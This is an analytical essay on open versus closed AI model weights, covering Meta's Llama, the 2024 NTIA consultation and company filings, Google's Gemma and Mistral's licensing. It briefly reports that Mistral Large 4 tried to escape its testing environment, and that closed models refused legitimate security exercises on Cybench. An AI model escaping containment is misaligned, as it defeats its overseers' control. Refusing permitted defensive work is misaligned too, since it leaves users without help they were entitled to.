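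A reader commenting on *Zuckerberg* (2024), a post on the Linux developer news site LWN, compared training data to source code, as Schneier does, and weights to machine code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The comparison is useful, but it makes weights sound harder to change than they are. Changing a program's behaviour by editing its machine code is slow, specialist work, while a small team can fine-tune an open model in a few hours. But users can't easily find which part of the training caused a fault, remove it and retrain the model.

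Improvements to Llama also don't accumulate as they do in Linux, where thousands of programmers can contribute to one version. Developers who fine-tune Llama for law or medicine produce separate models, and Meta trains the next generation itself on its own GPUs. Outsiders do improve the software for running the models, which helps Meta, and this part of Zuckerberg's comparison held up best. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, went further and told Goldman that the work of outside developers had helped Meta catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

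The most important difference between Linux and Llama for users is funding. Many companies fund work on Linux, so the project would survive if any one of them left, but Llama depended on Meta alone. A business that built on Llama could keep its current model forever but depended on Meta to publish a better one, so it escaped only part of the lock-in that Zuckerberg warned about.

### The safety argument

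Zuckerberg treated accidental and deliberate harm separately. He argued that open models should cause less accidental harm because more people can examine them. For deliberate harm, he proposed a test of marginal risk, comparing a model with what someone could already find through a search engine. He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms, and in that case he wanted AI to be widely available so that "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". He reasoned that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions would win because they would have more computing power to run them. Meta already took this approach on its social networks, using large AI systems to catch spammers who had smaller ones.

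Spam is a favourable example because Meta can miss thousands of fake accounts without disaster. Other attackers need to succeed only once. If defenders stop 99.9% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A successful phishing email costs someone money, but a successful release of a dangerous pathogen could kill a great many people, and extra GPUs won't produce and distribute a vaccine in time. Computer security lies somewhere between these cases. A software company can use the same model as a hacker to find weaknesses before publishing its code, but every customer still has to install the fixes.

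Zuckerberg's argument that large institutions can use open models to check small attackers is a weak reason to publish weights. Governments and large companies can buy access to closed models or obtain them under special agreements, so they don't need open weights for this. Open weights mainly help smaller defenders, such as a hospital that can't send its data outside, but they help small attackers too. His claim works better as an argument about power, because if a few companies control the only strong models, nobody else can check those companies.

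His marginal-risk test is reasonable and suited the models of 2024, but a model can pass it and its successor can fail it a year later. One LWN reader compared publishing sufficiently powerful AI to handing out kits for nuclear or biological weapons, because attacking is easier than defending. Another replied that knowledge of such weapons is already widespread and that producing them is the hard part. That reply is persuasive as long as models mostly supply information, but less so if they can also guide an unskilled person through the practical work. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety research, didn't oppose open language models but told Goldman that it was not appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions". In his letter, Zuckerberg named no level of capability at which Meta would stop releasing open models.

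### Keeping models from China

Some people wanted American companies to keep their weights private so that China could not use them. Zuckerberg replied that this wouldn't work, because America's adversaries were good at espionage and "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". He argued that closed models would end up with big American companies and hostile states, while start-ups and universities would lack access. Hasnain, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a blog post on Zuckerberg's letter, first reacted to this passage with "yikes" and then decided it made sense.

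Zuckerberg was right about the size of the weights. At one byte per weight, the largest Llama fits on a 512-gigabyte drive. But a company can also respond to easy theft by improving its security, and he admitted that most technology companies were far from making theft difficult. Stealing weights also takes a capable intelligence service, while publishing them gives them free to every company, university and military unit. In November 2024, as Goldman recounts, Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama, despite the licence's ban on military use.

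That doesn't show that withholding Llama would have made much difference. An early Llama was well behind the frontier, and Chinese developers were training strong models of their own. By April 2025 Meta was comparing its newest open model with one from DeepSeek. Zuckerberg's conclusion that closing American models would not keep China from having good ones has held up, though mostly because Chinese developers trained their own rather than because of theft. His hope that openness would give the United States a lasting lead looks much weaker.

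### The dispute over the words "open source"

Meta called Llama open source from the second version on, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected each time. The OSI's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* accused Meta of confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". An open source licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of work, but Meta's limited very large companies and banned certain uses. The OSI's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* repeated the complaint about the Llama 3 licences. It added that the new definition of open source AI wasn't needed to see the problem, because the licences failed the ordinary definition for software.

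The definition of open source also has legal consequences, as DailyAI's *Open Source Initiative disagrees with Meta on ‘open’ AI* (2024) pointed out, because the European Union's AI Act treats open source models more lightly in some respects.

Clegg told Goldman that the critics reminded him of people who insist that only vinyl is good music. He said that only a few scientific and low-performing models would fit the strict definition, and that nobody owned "these two English words". He was right that few capable models would meet the definition, but this didn't address the complaint about the licence. Meta could have chosen a permissive licence without publishing any data, as Mistral had for Mixtral. According to the Open Source Initiative, Google and Microsoft had begun to write "open weights" instead of "open source".

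### Llama 4 and the forecasts

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, after reportedly delaying them more than once because they missed its targets, according to The AI Economy's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025). The larger, Maverick, had 400 billion weights and used 17 billion of them for any one token. Meta did not release its most powerful model, Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion weights, because it was still training. In a video, Zuckerberg repeated that open source models would prevail, as Heise's *Llama 4* reported. But the licence terms had tightened. Both released models were multimodal, meaning they handled images as well as text, and a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum noted that the licence excluded Europeans from Llama 4's multimodal models.

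Zuckerberg had forecast that Llama would lead the industry from 2025, but it did not. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o, which was eleven months old, and matched DeepSeek's V3 on reasoning and coding. Meta also described Behemoth as among the smartest models in the world, but claimed state-of-the-art results only among "non-reasoning" models, which excluded systems such as OpenAI's o1 that work through a problem at length before answering.

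Meta's claims about Maverick's performance were unreliable. Meta advertised the model's high score on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but the score came from an "experimental chat version". As he was leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He added that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. Meta never released Behemoth. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an overview written nine months after the launch, still described it as a preview, and the technical notes in *Llama 4* attribute its cancellation to poor performance.

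Zuckerberg had also predicted that most developers would begin to use mainly open models with the release of Llama 3.1. Llama downloads did grow quickly, from more than 300 million in July 2024, by Meta's count, to over 600 million that November, according to Goldman. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated at the time that over 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. But one developer can download a model many times without putting it into a product, and Lambert's figure excluded closed models. Businesses still sent most of their paid work to closed models in 2025, and developers who wanted open weights increasingly chose Chinese ones.

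In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people (Nolan, 2025). Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026.

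## The US government's 2024 consultation and the argument for a mix of open and closed models

Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft all responded to a public consultation held in 2024 by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Meta responded four months before Zuckerberg published his letter on open source AI. Its response was more guarded than the letter and acknowledged that the company might not publish every model. OpenAI argued that the country needed both open and closed models.

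### What NTIA asked

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department, through NTIA, to consult the public and report to him on open weights. NTIA published its questions on 21 February 2024 in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* and asked for answers by 27 March. The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon.

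NTIA asked whether weights like those of today's closed models would become public anyway, and how long an open model takes to match a closed one. It also asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, and how open weights affect competition and research. Other questions were whether anyone can regain control of published weights, and whether the order's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would remain a useful measure of risk. NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments.

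The replies are easier to compare than the companies' launch announcements because OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all wrote to NTIA in the same month about the same questions, and each had to describe the rules it would accept. They were still lobbying, since any rule would probably apply to them. NTIA also let respondents skip questions, and OpenAI wrote a short essay instead of going through the list.

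### OpenAI's filing

OpenAI (2024) began with the company's history, from the staged release of GPT-2 to the GPT-3 API. It repeated two of the company's three original reasons for the API, revenue and the ability to respond to misuse, but left out the third, an argument about GPT-3's size that would have been hard to defend by 2024.

OpenAI also listed the models it had openly released since then, including CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It acknowledged that open weights benefit researchers and users, but it had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2.

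OpenAI's main evidence for API access was a recent case. Working with Microsoft, it had found and disrupted hackers backed by several governments who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations. OpenAI argued that it could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

OpenAI was right that API access had let it detect hackers and close their accounts. This is a better argument than any it had offered in 2020, when it had almost no examples of misuse. An API provider can see who is attacking whom and warn the targets. The case is weaker evidence that keeping the models closed prevented harm. OpenAI did not tell NTIA how much the models had helped the hackers, or whether they moved to another model after losing their accounts. Llama 2 was already free to download, though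 it was less capable than GPT-4.

OpenAI concluded from this history that open weights and API access were both useful and that "the best American AI ecosystem will include both". It proposed that any developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model should test whether it could contribute to a catastrophe, and should reduce any high risk before releasing it, whether as open weights or through an API. OpenAI would have exempted cheaper models, because they were unlikely to be that dangerous and the tests could use up much of a small developer's budget.

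OpenAI added that tests of an open model should cover modified versions. If a malicious user can fine-tune a model to be better at designing weapons, testing only the released version underestimates the risk. OpenAI said it already did some of this testing on its own models.

The same test would often give different results for the two kinds of release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at the time rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and barred the company from deploying any model still rated above Medium after safeguards. Suppose two companies follow this policy and each train a model that rates High for biology. One offers its model through an API, so it can filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts and perhaps bring the rating down to Medium. The other wants to publish its weights. It can train the model to refuse dangerous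 requests, but users can undo that training, so the model would still rate High and the company couldn't release it. OpenAI conceded that developers of open models "may be unable to rely on system-level safeguards".

This outcome suits OpenAI commercially, but that doesn't make the rule unfair, because open models and APIs differ in what the developer can do after release. For the rule to be even-handed, testers would have to attack the API's safeguards as hard as they attack an open model's, using jailbreaks and any fine-tuning the provider offers. OpenAI asked for testing of modified open models but did not specify an equivalent test for APIs.

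In case open models fail, OpenAI suggested making the rest of society harder to attack. Companies that synthesise DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and power grid operators could get early access to a model to find their own weaknesses. OpenAI expected that frontier capabilities would "eventually proliferate widely" whatever any one company did. On that view, keeping a model closed mainly delays the spread of its capabilities, and the value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses it to prepare.

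### What supporting "both" commits a company to

People who say they support both open and closed models may mean only that both kinds should exist. They may also mean that regulators should hold both to the same safety test, or that a company should publish its own best model. OpenAI never made the last of these claims.

A closed developer gives up very little by arguing that open and closed models should both exist. Meta, Mistral and others were already publishing weights in 2024, so OpenAI could praise the mix without publishing weights itself. The argument was still worth making, because some people wanted the government to intervene. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked the government in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) to stop the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. MLCommons, an industry body whose members include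 both open and closed developers, wanted to preserve developers' ability to publish weights.

A safety test applied to both open and closed models can stop a particular release, so it can conflict with the goal of having a mix of the two. If every frontier model eventually rated High before safeguards, the test could mean that only weaker models were released with open weights. A company that wants both kinds at every level of capability would have to accept more risk from open models or find safeguards that still work after fine-tuning.

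Neither claim implies that a company has a duty to publish its best model, and even Meta did not accept such a duty. Establishing one would need a separate argument, such as Zuckerberg's claim that concentrating power in a few closed developers is itself dangerous.

### Meta and Microsoft on the same questions

Meta (2024) wrote that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", given the cost of training, and cited estimates that the next generation of models would cost over $1 billion. Meta said it had withheld Audiobox, a voice generator, because people could use it for impersonation, and had not published a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It judged each release case by case. When Meta launched a closed flagship in April 2026, it took an option it had described to the government two years earlier, one Zuckerberg's letter had barely hinted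 at.

Meta admitted that flaws in an open model can be harder to fix, but repeated its argument from the Llama 2 launch that outside testing makes open models safer. It added that an attacker who finds a flaw in a closed model is unlikely to report it. Meta said Llama 2 users had sent dozens of improvements, requests and bug reports, which had shaped its next models. It also warned that closed developers could lose their weights to leaks or theft, and that nobody outside would then know how to respond.

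Meta had weak evidence for its forecast that open models would match and then exceed closed ones. It pointed out that Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks, but GPT-3 was nearly four years old by then and GPT-4 had been out for a year. Llama 3.1, released in July, was much better evidence.

Microsoft (2024) spent more of its reply on definitions. It asked NTIA to distinguish "open source", which concerns a user's legal freedoms, from "availability", which concerns how many people can get the model. It advised governments worried about dangerous models spreading to regulate availability, whatever the licence. This advice was useful because a thief can copy a model that has no licence.

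Microsoft preferred voluntary standards for most risks but made an exception for models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argued that the harm from these models could be so great that it might not matter how widely the developer had distributed them, and that the government could require licences for the models or the computers running them, or restrict exports. OpenAI had not asked for anything so binding, and Meta opposed new "hard law" for the time being. Microsoft had interests in both closed and open models, as OpenAI's main investor and as a cloud company that hosts open models, and a rule covering only the worst capabilities would have had little effect on either business.

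| Company | Position | Evidence offered | Request to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The US needs both open weights and APIs | State-backed hackers it cut off; its biology study of GPT-4 | Help build better risk tests; keep rules flexible; don't expect catastrophic-risk tests of cheaper models |
| Meta | Open release is usually better and safer, but not for every model | Llama 2 users' bug reports; Llama 2 beating GPT-3; the wide use of PyTorch | Minimise limits on open models; fund the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models; agree common standards |
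| Microsoft | Both kinds need responsible release; target specific risks | The value of open source software; safety tools built on open models | Voluntary release standards; possible licences or export limits for weapons-related capabilities |

Meta and OpenAI disagreed most clearly about which models to examine. OpenAI used the cost of training as a rough guide to danger. In reply to NTIA's question about the 10²⁶ threshold, Meta argued that computing power was a poor guide, because a small model fine-tuned for a specific purpose could be as risky as a large one and training was getting cheaper. The two positions are closer than they look. Cost is a simple way to choose which models to test, and it works if the most expensive models reach a dangerous capability first. It works less well a year or two later, when others can reach the same capability on a budget too small to trigger testing.

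### How to measure marginal risk

OpenAI proposed testing expensive models for catastrophic risk, while Meta and Microsoft wanted the government to judge open weights by their marginal risk. Stanford HAI (2024), a university AI institute, defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase risk relative to closed models or older technologies such as search engines. Meta credited the method to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published in February 2024. NTIA found that commenters generally agreed with Meta and Microsoft's approach.

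Meta used phishing, in which an email tricks someone into giving up a password, as an example of how to assess a specific threat. The first step is to ask what criminals can already do without AI, and they have sent convincing emails for decades. The next is to ask whether a closed model would help them just as much, which it might, since API safeguards are fallible. The last is to look at the defences. Multi-factor authentication protects an account regardless of who or what wrote the email, and language models are good at detecting phishing. Meta concluded that open models did not necessarily increase the risk.

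NTIA used the same method as Meta and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), judged that in the near term open weights might give cyber attackers the most extra help with phishing and similar tricks. Meta considered whether criminals need a model to write a phishing email, while NTIA also considered how many they could send and whether police could keep up. The method shows where people disagree but doesn't provide the data they lack.

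In its own report, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models and non-AI technology, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. NTIA included the last condition because nobody can recall those older models, so a restriction works best on weights that are still private.

That condition also allows small increases in risk to add up. Suppose 110 people could carry out some attack with the AI models already available. A new open model that raises the number to 111 looks tolerable. If the next nine releases each add one more, every release passes, but there are ten new attackers. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2019, when it published the full GPT-2 partly because it was only slightly more persuasive than the version already out. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models did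 not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. A regulator could address the problem by comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date as well as with the newest rival, but NTIA did not propose this.

### OpenAI's claim about GPT-4 and biology

OpenAI gave NTIA one example of its testing. It had studied whether GPT-4 could help people create biological threats and "concluded that it poses no significant marginal risk". It did not tell NTIA how many people took part, how large the effect was or what the margin of error was. This conclusion could therefore mean that GPT-4 hardly helped, or that it helped somewhat but the study was too small for OpenAI to be sure. The difference matters because even a small increase in the number of people able to make biological weapons is serious.

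Taken at face value, the result weakened OpenAI's case for keeping GPT-4's weights private, since it suggested the model added no significant risk in biology. OpenAI also told NTIA that safeguards mattered little for the moment, because even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky. By the test OpenAI recommended for everyone, then, its catastrophic-risk ratings gave it little reason to withhold GPT-4. The remaining reasons were ordinary misuse, such as by the hackers, and commercial competition, which Sutskever had named a year earlier as the more pressing reason for secrecy about how OpenAI built the model.

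NTIA agreed about the models of the time, finding that none, open or closed, gave people more help with such weapons than they could get from the internet. It added that better reasoning or training on specialised data could change this. Because tests of existing models reveal little about later ones, as NTIA also noted, a result for GPT-4 is a poor guide to the much stronger models of 2026.

### What NTIA recommended in July 2024

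NTIA published its report on 30 July, a week after Llama 3.1 came out. It considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring for danger without intervening, and chose the last. It did not find enough evidence to justify restrictions, or to rule them out for future models.

NTIA had several reasons for not restricting open weights yet. Under a restriction, researchers would lose access to the models they needed to study the risks of open weights. Developers in other countries would continue to publish their weights, and some lawyers might argue that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. A rule for large models would also miss some existing harm, because people were using open models with far fewer than 10 billion weights to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent.

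The plan was to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a risk crossed one. Much of it depended on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. NTIA recommended that the government encourage, and in some cases compel, audits of the most advanced closed models, because those models show what open models will soon be able to do. So although the report was about open weights, some of the heaviest obligations it considered would have fallen on closed developers.

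An appendix used a grid to show how a threshold might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a master's degree could do it using supplies that anyone can legally order, the government should consider restricting either the models or the supplies. If it took a doctorate and the seller already had to track purchases, the government would not need to act. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left specialists to set the real thresholds.

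Nobody can withdraw published weights, so waiting for evidence of danger is harder to justify than it would be if a mistake could be corrected. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a danger might arrive only after a model with that danger was out. Watching closed models for early signs of danger works only if they stay far enough ahead of open models for an agency to test a model, reach a decision and defend it in court. A lead of a few weeks would be too short. NTIA also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks, so its recommendation depended on staff and testing facilities that didn't exist.

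NTIA's (2024) announcement was more favourable to open models than its report. It described the recommendations as "embracing openness", although the report took no position on whether open models did more good than harm overall. IBM, which favours open models, welcomed the report and asked the government to invest faster in adopting open source AI (Axios, 2024). Axios listed Google and OpenAI as losers, which seems wrong about OpenAI, at least judging by its filing. OpenAI had not asked for restrictions on open weights, and it could still sell closed models under the report's recommendations.

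### Federal policy since the report

In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had led to NTIA's work, and his administration then asked for its own advice. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, urged the White House to promote open source, while Microsoft's summary of its filing concentrated on infrastructure, skills and access to data. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan favoured encouraging open models and left developers to choose how to release them. The Biden and Trump administrations reached similar policies on open weights for different reasons, with NTIA stressing the lack of evidence for restrictions and Trump's officials stressing American leadership.

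By July 2026 the government had tried to take a larger part in evaluating AI models and deciding when companies should release them, TechRadar reported. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter that month supporting open weights and warning against premature restrictions. Google and OpenAI, which both sell mostly closed models, joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Signing did not contradict what OpenAI had told NTIA, because it could support an open-weight ecosystem without publishing its own best model.

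## Google and Mistral: companies that publish some models and sell access to others

When OpenAI praised a mix of open and closed models to NTIA in 2024, Google and Mistral were already releasing both. Google gives away its small Gemma models and sells access to Gemini, its flagship. Mistral has at different times kept its best model closed, published it for research only and given it away. Both companies signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights, but they decide what to publish very differently.

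### The 2023 memo

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal document arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Fortune (2023) named him as the author after the document leaked. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the full text for the research firm SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, stressing that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

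Within weeks of the leak of Meta's LLaMA that March, Sernau had seen students and hobbyists solve problems that Google still considered open, largely thanks to a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA stores the changes to a table of weights as two much thinner tables, which are multiplied together to give an adjustment for every weight. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two tables of 4,096 by 8 hold 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Sernau put the cost of such an update at about $100, and people could share their updates and combine them.

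He concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He also called control over access "a fiction", because anyone with bad intentions could pick a free model instead. He thought Google should publish the weights of its small language models and profit from the work outsiders would do on them, as it had with Android and as Meta was doing by accident.

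His evidence was too weak to support his conclusion. He cited Koala, a $100 chatbot from Berkeley, and wrote that more than half the time people either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. That figure counts ties in Koala's favour, and he admitted that ChatGPT was still slightly ahead. Vicuna, another of his examples, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. It showed that a small team could imitate a closed model cheaply, which is much easier than overtaking one. Many of these projects also started from weights that Meta had paid to train.

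Sernau expected small models that improve quickly to beat giant ones. Open models did catch up on some tests, but those models were giant too. GLM-5.2, which matched Claude Opus 4.8 on imec's coding tasks in July 2026, ran on eight B200 GPUs. Businesses also kept paying for closed models. His advice to publish small models held up better, since Google began doing so the following February. It is unknown whether he influenced that decision, and Hassabis's reaction suggests that Google did not adopt his reasoning.

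### Why Gemma is open and Gemini is closed

Google released the fourth generation of Gemma on 2 April 2026, in four sizes. The smallest run on phones. The largest has 31 billion weights, which take up 62 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. In June, Google added a version for laptops (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). Google had published earlier generations under a stricter licence of its own (The Decoder, *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*). Gemma 4 uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, the Gemma family's first to meet the Open Source Initiative's standard for software.

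Google explained the new licence in *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open source blog. The company wanted to let people modify the models as they saw fit, run them privately without a cloud, and work under well-understood terms instead of "prescriptive terms of service". It also wrote that open technology benefits both the company and users.

These are sound reasons for publishing Gemma, but they would apply just as well to Gemini. In its launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, Google wrote only that the open models "complement our Gemini models". Hassabis had given a fuller answer on Google DeepMind's podcast in 2024. He thought openness was almost always good, except for technology that can also do serious harm. He considered open release fine for the moment but thought it would become dangerous within two to four years, or once AI systems could act more independently. He suggested that laboratories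 might publish only models about a year behind the frontier, and thought Gemma already roughly fitted that rule.

Hassabis's two to four years began to run out in 2026, when Google loosened Gemma's licence and advertised Gemma 4 for "agentic workflows", in which a model plans and carries out tasks with other software. Both steps are consistent with his rule if a model this small still can't do much harm. But Google also claimed that Gemma 4 offered "frontier-level capabilities" on far less hardware. If that is accurate, the lag he relied on is short.

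Google also has a commercial reason to limit Gemma to 31 billion weights. Customers with harder tasks still need Gemini, so Gemma takes few sales from it and brings Google some business. Google offered the new models to its cloud customers on launch day, as Seroter (2026) announced in *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*. Android developers can use the smallest ones to build features that will later work with Gemini Nano 4, Google's own model for phones. This is close to what Sernau meant by owning the platform on which other people innovate.

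### Mistral changes its mind

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on LLaMA at Meta. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*, the company's stated mission is to make frontier AI more accessible and easier to adapt, and to give organisations more control over where it runs and what happens to their data. This is mainly an argument about customers' independence, and it suits a European company competing with American ones. In keeping with this mission, Mistral released Mixtral under the Apache 2.0 licence.

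On 26 February 2024 Mistral released its best model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. Mistral ranked it second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API, according to DAIR.AI's *Mistral Large*. Microsoft began selling access to the model on its Azure cloud and invested $16 million in Mistral, a figure from Wikipedia's article on the company. This was much less than the billions Microsoft had put into OpenAI, but access to Azure's customers was worth more to Mistral than the money. Mistral had no advertising business to fund its work, and an Apache 2.0 release would have let Microsoft sell the model without paying Mistral.

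Mistral has changed its policy on its larger models several times since then:

| Model | Date | Weights in total | What users could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | not disclosed | use the API |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | download it for research; pay for commercial use |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | not disclosed | use the API; business customers could also host it themselves |
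| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | download it and use it for anything, under Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1 trillion | download, adapt and use it commercially; pay to offer it as a service to others |

Mistral published the weights of Large 2 the day after Meta released Llama 3.1. When it launched Medium 3, Mistral hinted that it would "open" something large in the next few weeks, as Willison (2025) noted in *7th May 2025*, but Large 3 arrived seven months later.

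Mistral was quicker to keep its promise about Large 4. It opened an API preview on 6 October 2026, promised the weights for 27 October, and published them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 October. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes the licence, which Mistral calls the Ecosystem Open-Weight License, as a modified version of the MIT licence. A bank can run Large 4 for its own staff without paying Mistral, but a hosting company needs a separate commercial licence.

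The clause lets Mistral publish its best model without letting hosts undercut its API, the problem that had made closing the first Mistral Large attractive. Mistral has also profited from other developers' openness. In August 2026 it began selling access to GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*. A company that wanted to sell access to Large 4 would have to buy a licence from Mistral.

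### Mistral's security argument

Mistral spent the weeks between the preview and the release on security tests, and gave cybersecurity experts and government authorities a version with fewer restrictions for this purpose. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to get out of its testing environment, and that the company had expected and prevented this.

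Mistral argues that defenders need open models because closed ones refuse legitimate security work. Before fixing a software flaw, an engineer often has to prove that an attacker could exploit it, and a provider's filters may block the request. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral reported that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Mistral also argues, in Alliancy's *Avec Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI mise sur l'open weight*, that companies and states should not depend on a supplier that can switch off their defences at will.

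The Cybench comparison mostly measured the models' willingness to do the tasks, so it is weak evidence of their skill. It does show that a defender with an ordinary account may get no help from the closed models on such tasks. But an attacker can download Large 4 too, and Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier. In Mistral's own tests, the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests. Mistral also warned, according to iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), that the safeguards on its API do not carry over to copies that customers run, so customers have to build their own. A criminal running a copy has no reason to add them.

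### Two rules compared

Google decides which models to publish by size. It publishes none with more than 31 billion weights, about a thirtieth as many as Mistral Large 4 has. Size doesn't explain Mistral's choices. In October 2024 it kept a model with 3 billion weights closed while publishing one with 8 billion for research. rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds* lists Codestral, a model for writing code, among those whose weights Mistral does not publish. Coding is a large market, so Mistral may be holding back models it expects customers to pay for. However, it also withholds its content-moderation model, which is a less obvious source of income.

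Google publishes small models trained with the same technology as its current Gemini, but it has not published the weights of older Gemini models. Mistral released the weights of its flagship, Large 4, just 23 days after customers could first use it through the API.

Google dropped its licence restrictions on Gemma, while Mistral added one to its flagship model. Google could do this because it makes its money on a model it doesn't publish. Mistral was publishing the model it most needed to sell, so it charged hosting companies, the customers who could take the most business from it. Meta had reasoned similarly with its 700-million-user clause, but it set the limit by a company's size, whereas Mistral sets it by what the company sells.

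### Whether smaller or older models serve the aims of openness

Small models serve many researchers better than large ones because a university can run them on a single GPU. Google counted more than 100,000 variants of Gemma by April 2026, including a Bulgarian model from the institute INSAIT, and it worked with Yale on a version for cancer research. In December Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). But researchers can't learn everything about how the most capable systems behave from a 31-billion-weight model, since some abilities and failures may appear only in larger ones.

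Microsoft called Mistral Large 3 the "strongest fully open model developed outside of China" when it offered the model on its cloud. But the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* found that Mistral had provided no information about its training or fine-tuning data. As with Llama, researchers can't trace the model's faults back to its training text.

An older or smaller open-weight model gives its user as much independence from suppliers as a new one, provided it is good enough for the job. Mistral has retired its first model, Mistral 7B, from its API, but anyone with the weights can still run it. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) likewise directs API customers to Large 4 as of 31 October 2026, but those who downloaded Large 3 can keep it under its more generous licence. rgb.ir, writing for readers in Iran, considers a public licence more important than any benchmark score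 for someone who needs a model they can use. Europeans had a similar but milder worry in June 2026, when the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as iXBT reported. Google's Gemma would have been little help to a company that had built its products around those far more capable models. Mistral Large 4 would have been a closer substitute, but only for a customer with something like the eight GPUs that Mistral uses in its examples, or with a host that had paid for a licence.

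Small models help competition least at the frontier. Gemma lowers the price of simple work, and *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reported one billion downloads in August, up from 400 million in April. But Gemma competes mostly with other small models, including Mistral's, and doesn't give any rival the means to match Gemini. Google can therefore support open weights enthusiastically without weakening its position at the frontier.

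Mistral's policy does more for competition than Google's, because a company can adapt a model close to the frontier and build a product on it. The licence limits price competition, since other hosts can't sell Large 4 without Mistral's agreement. But any host can sell the older Large 3, so Mistral can't charge much more for Large 4 unless customers find it much better. Large 4 is also behind the frontier. Mistral claims the highest score among Western open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests, but its own documentation for the model shows Chinese open models ahead.

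## DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot: open weights from China and the dispute over distillation

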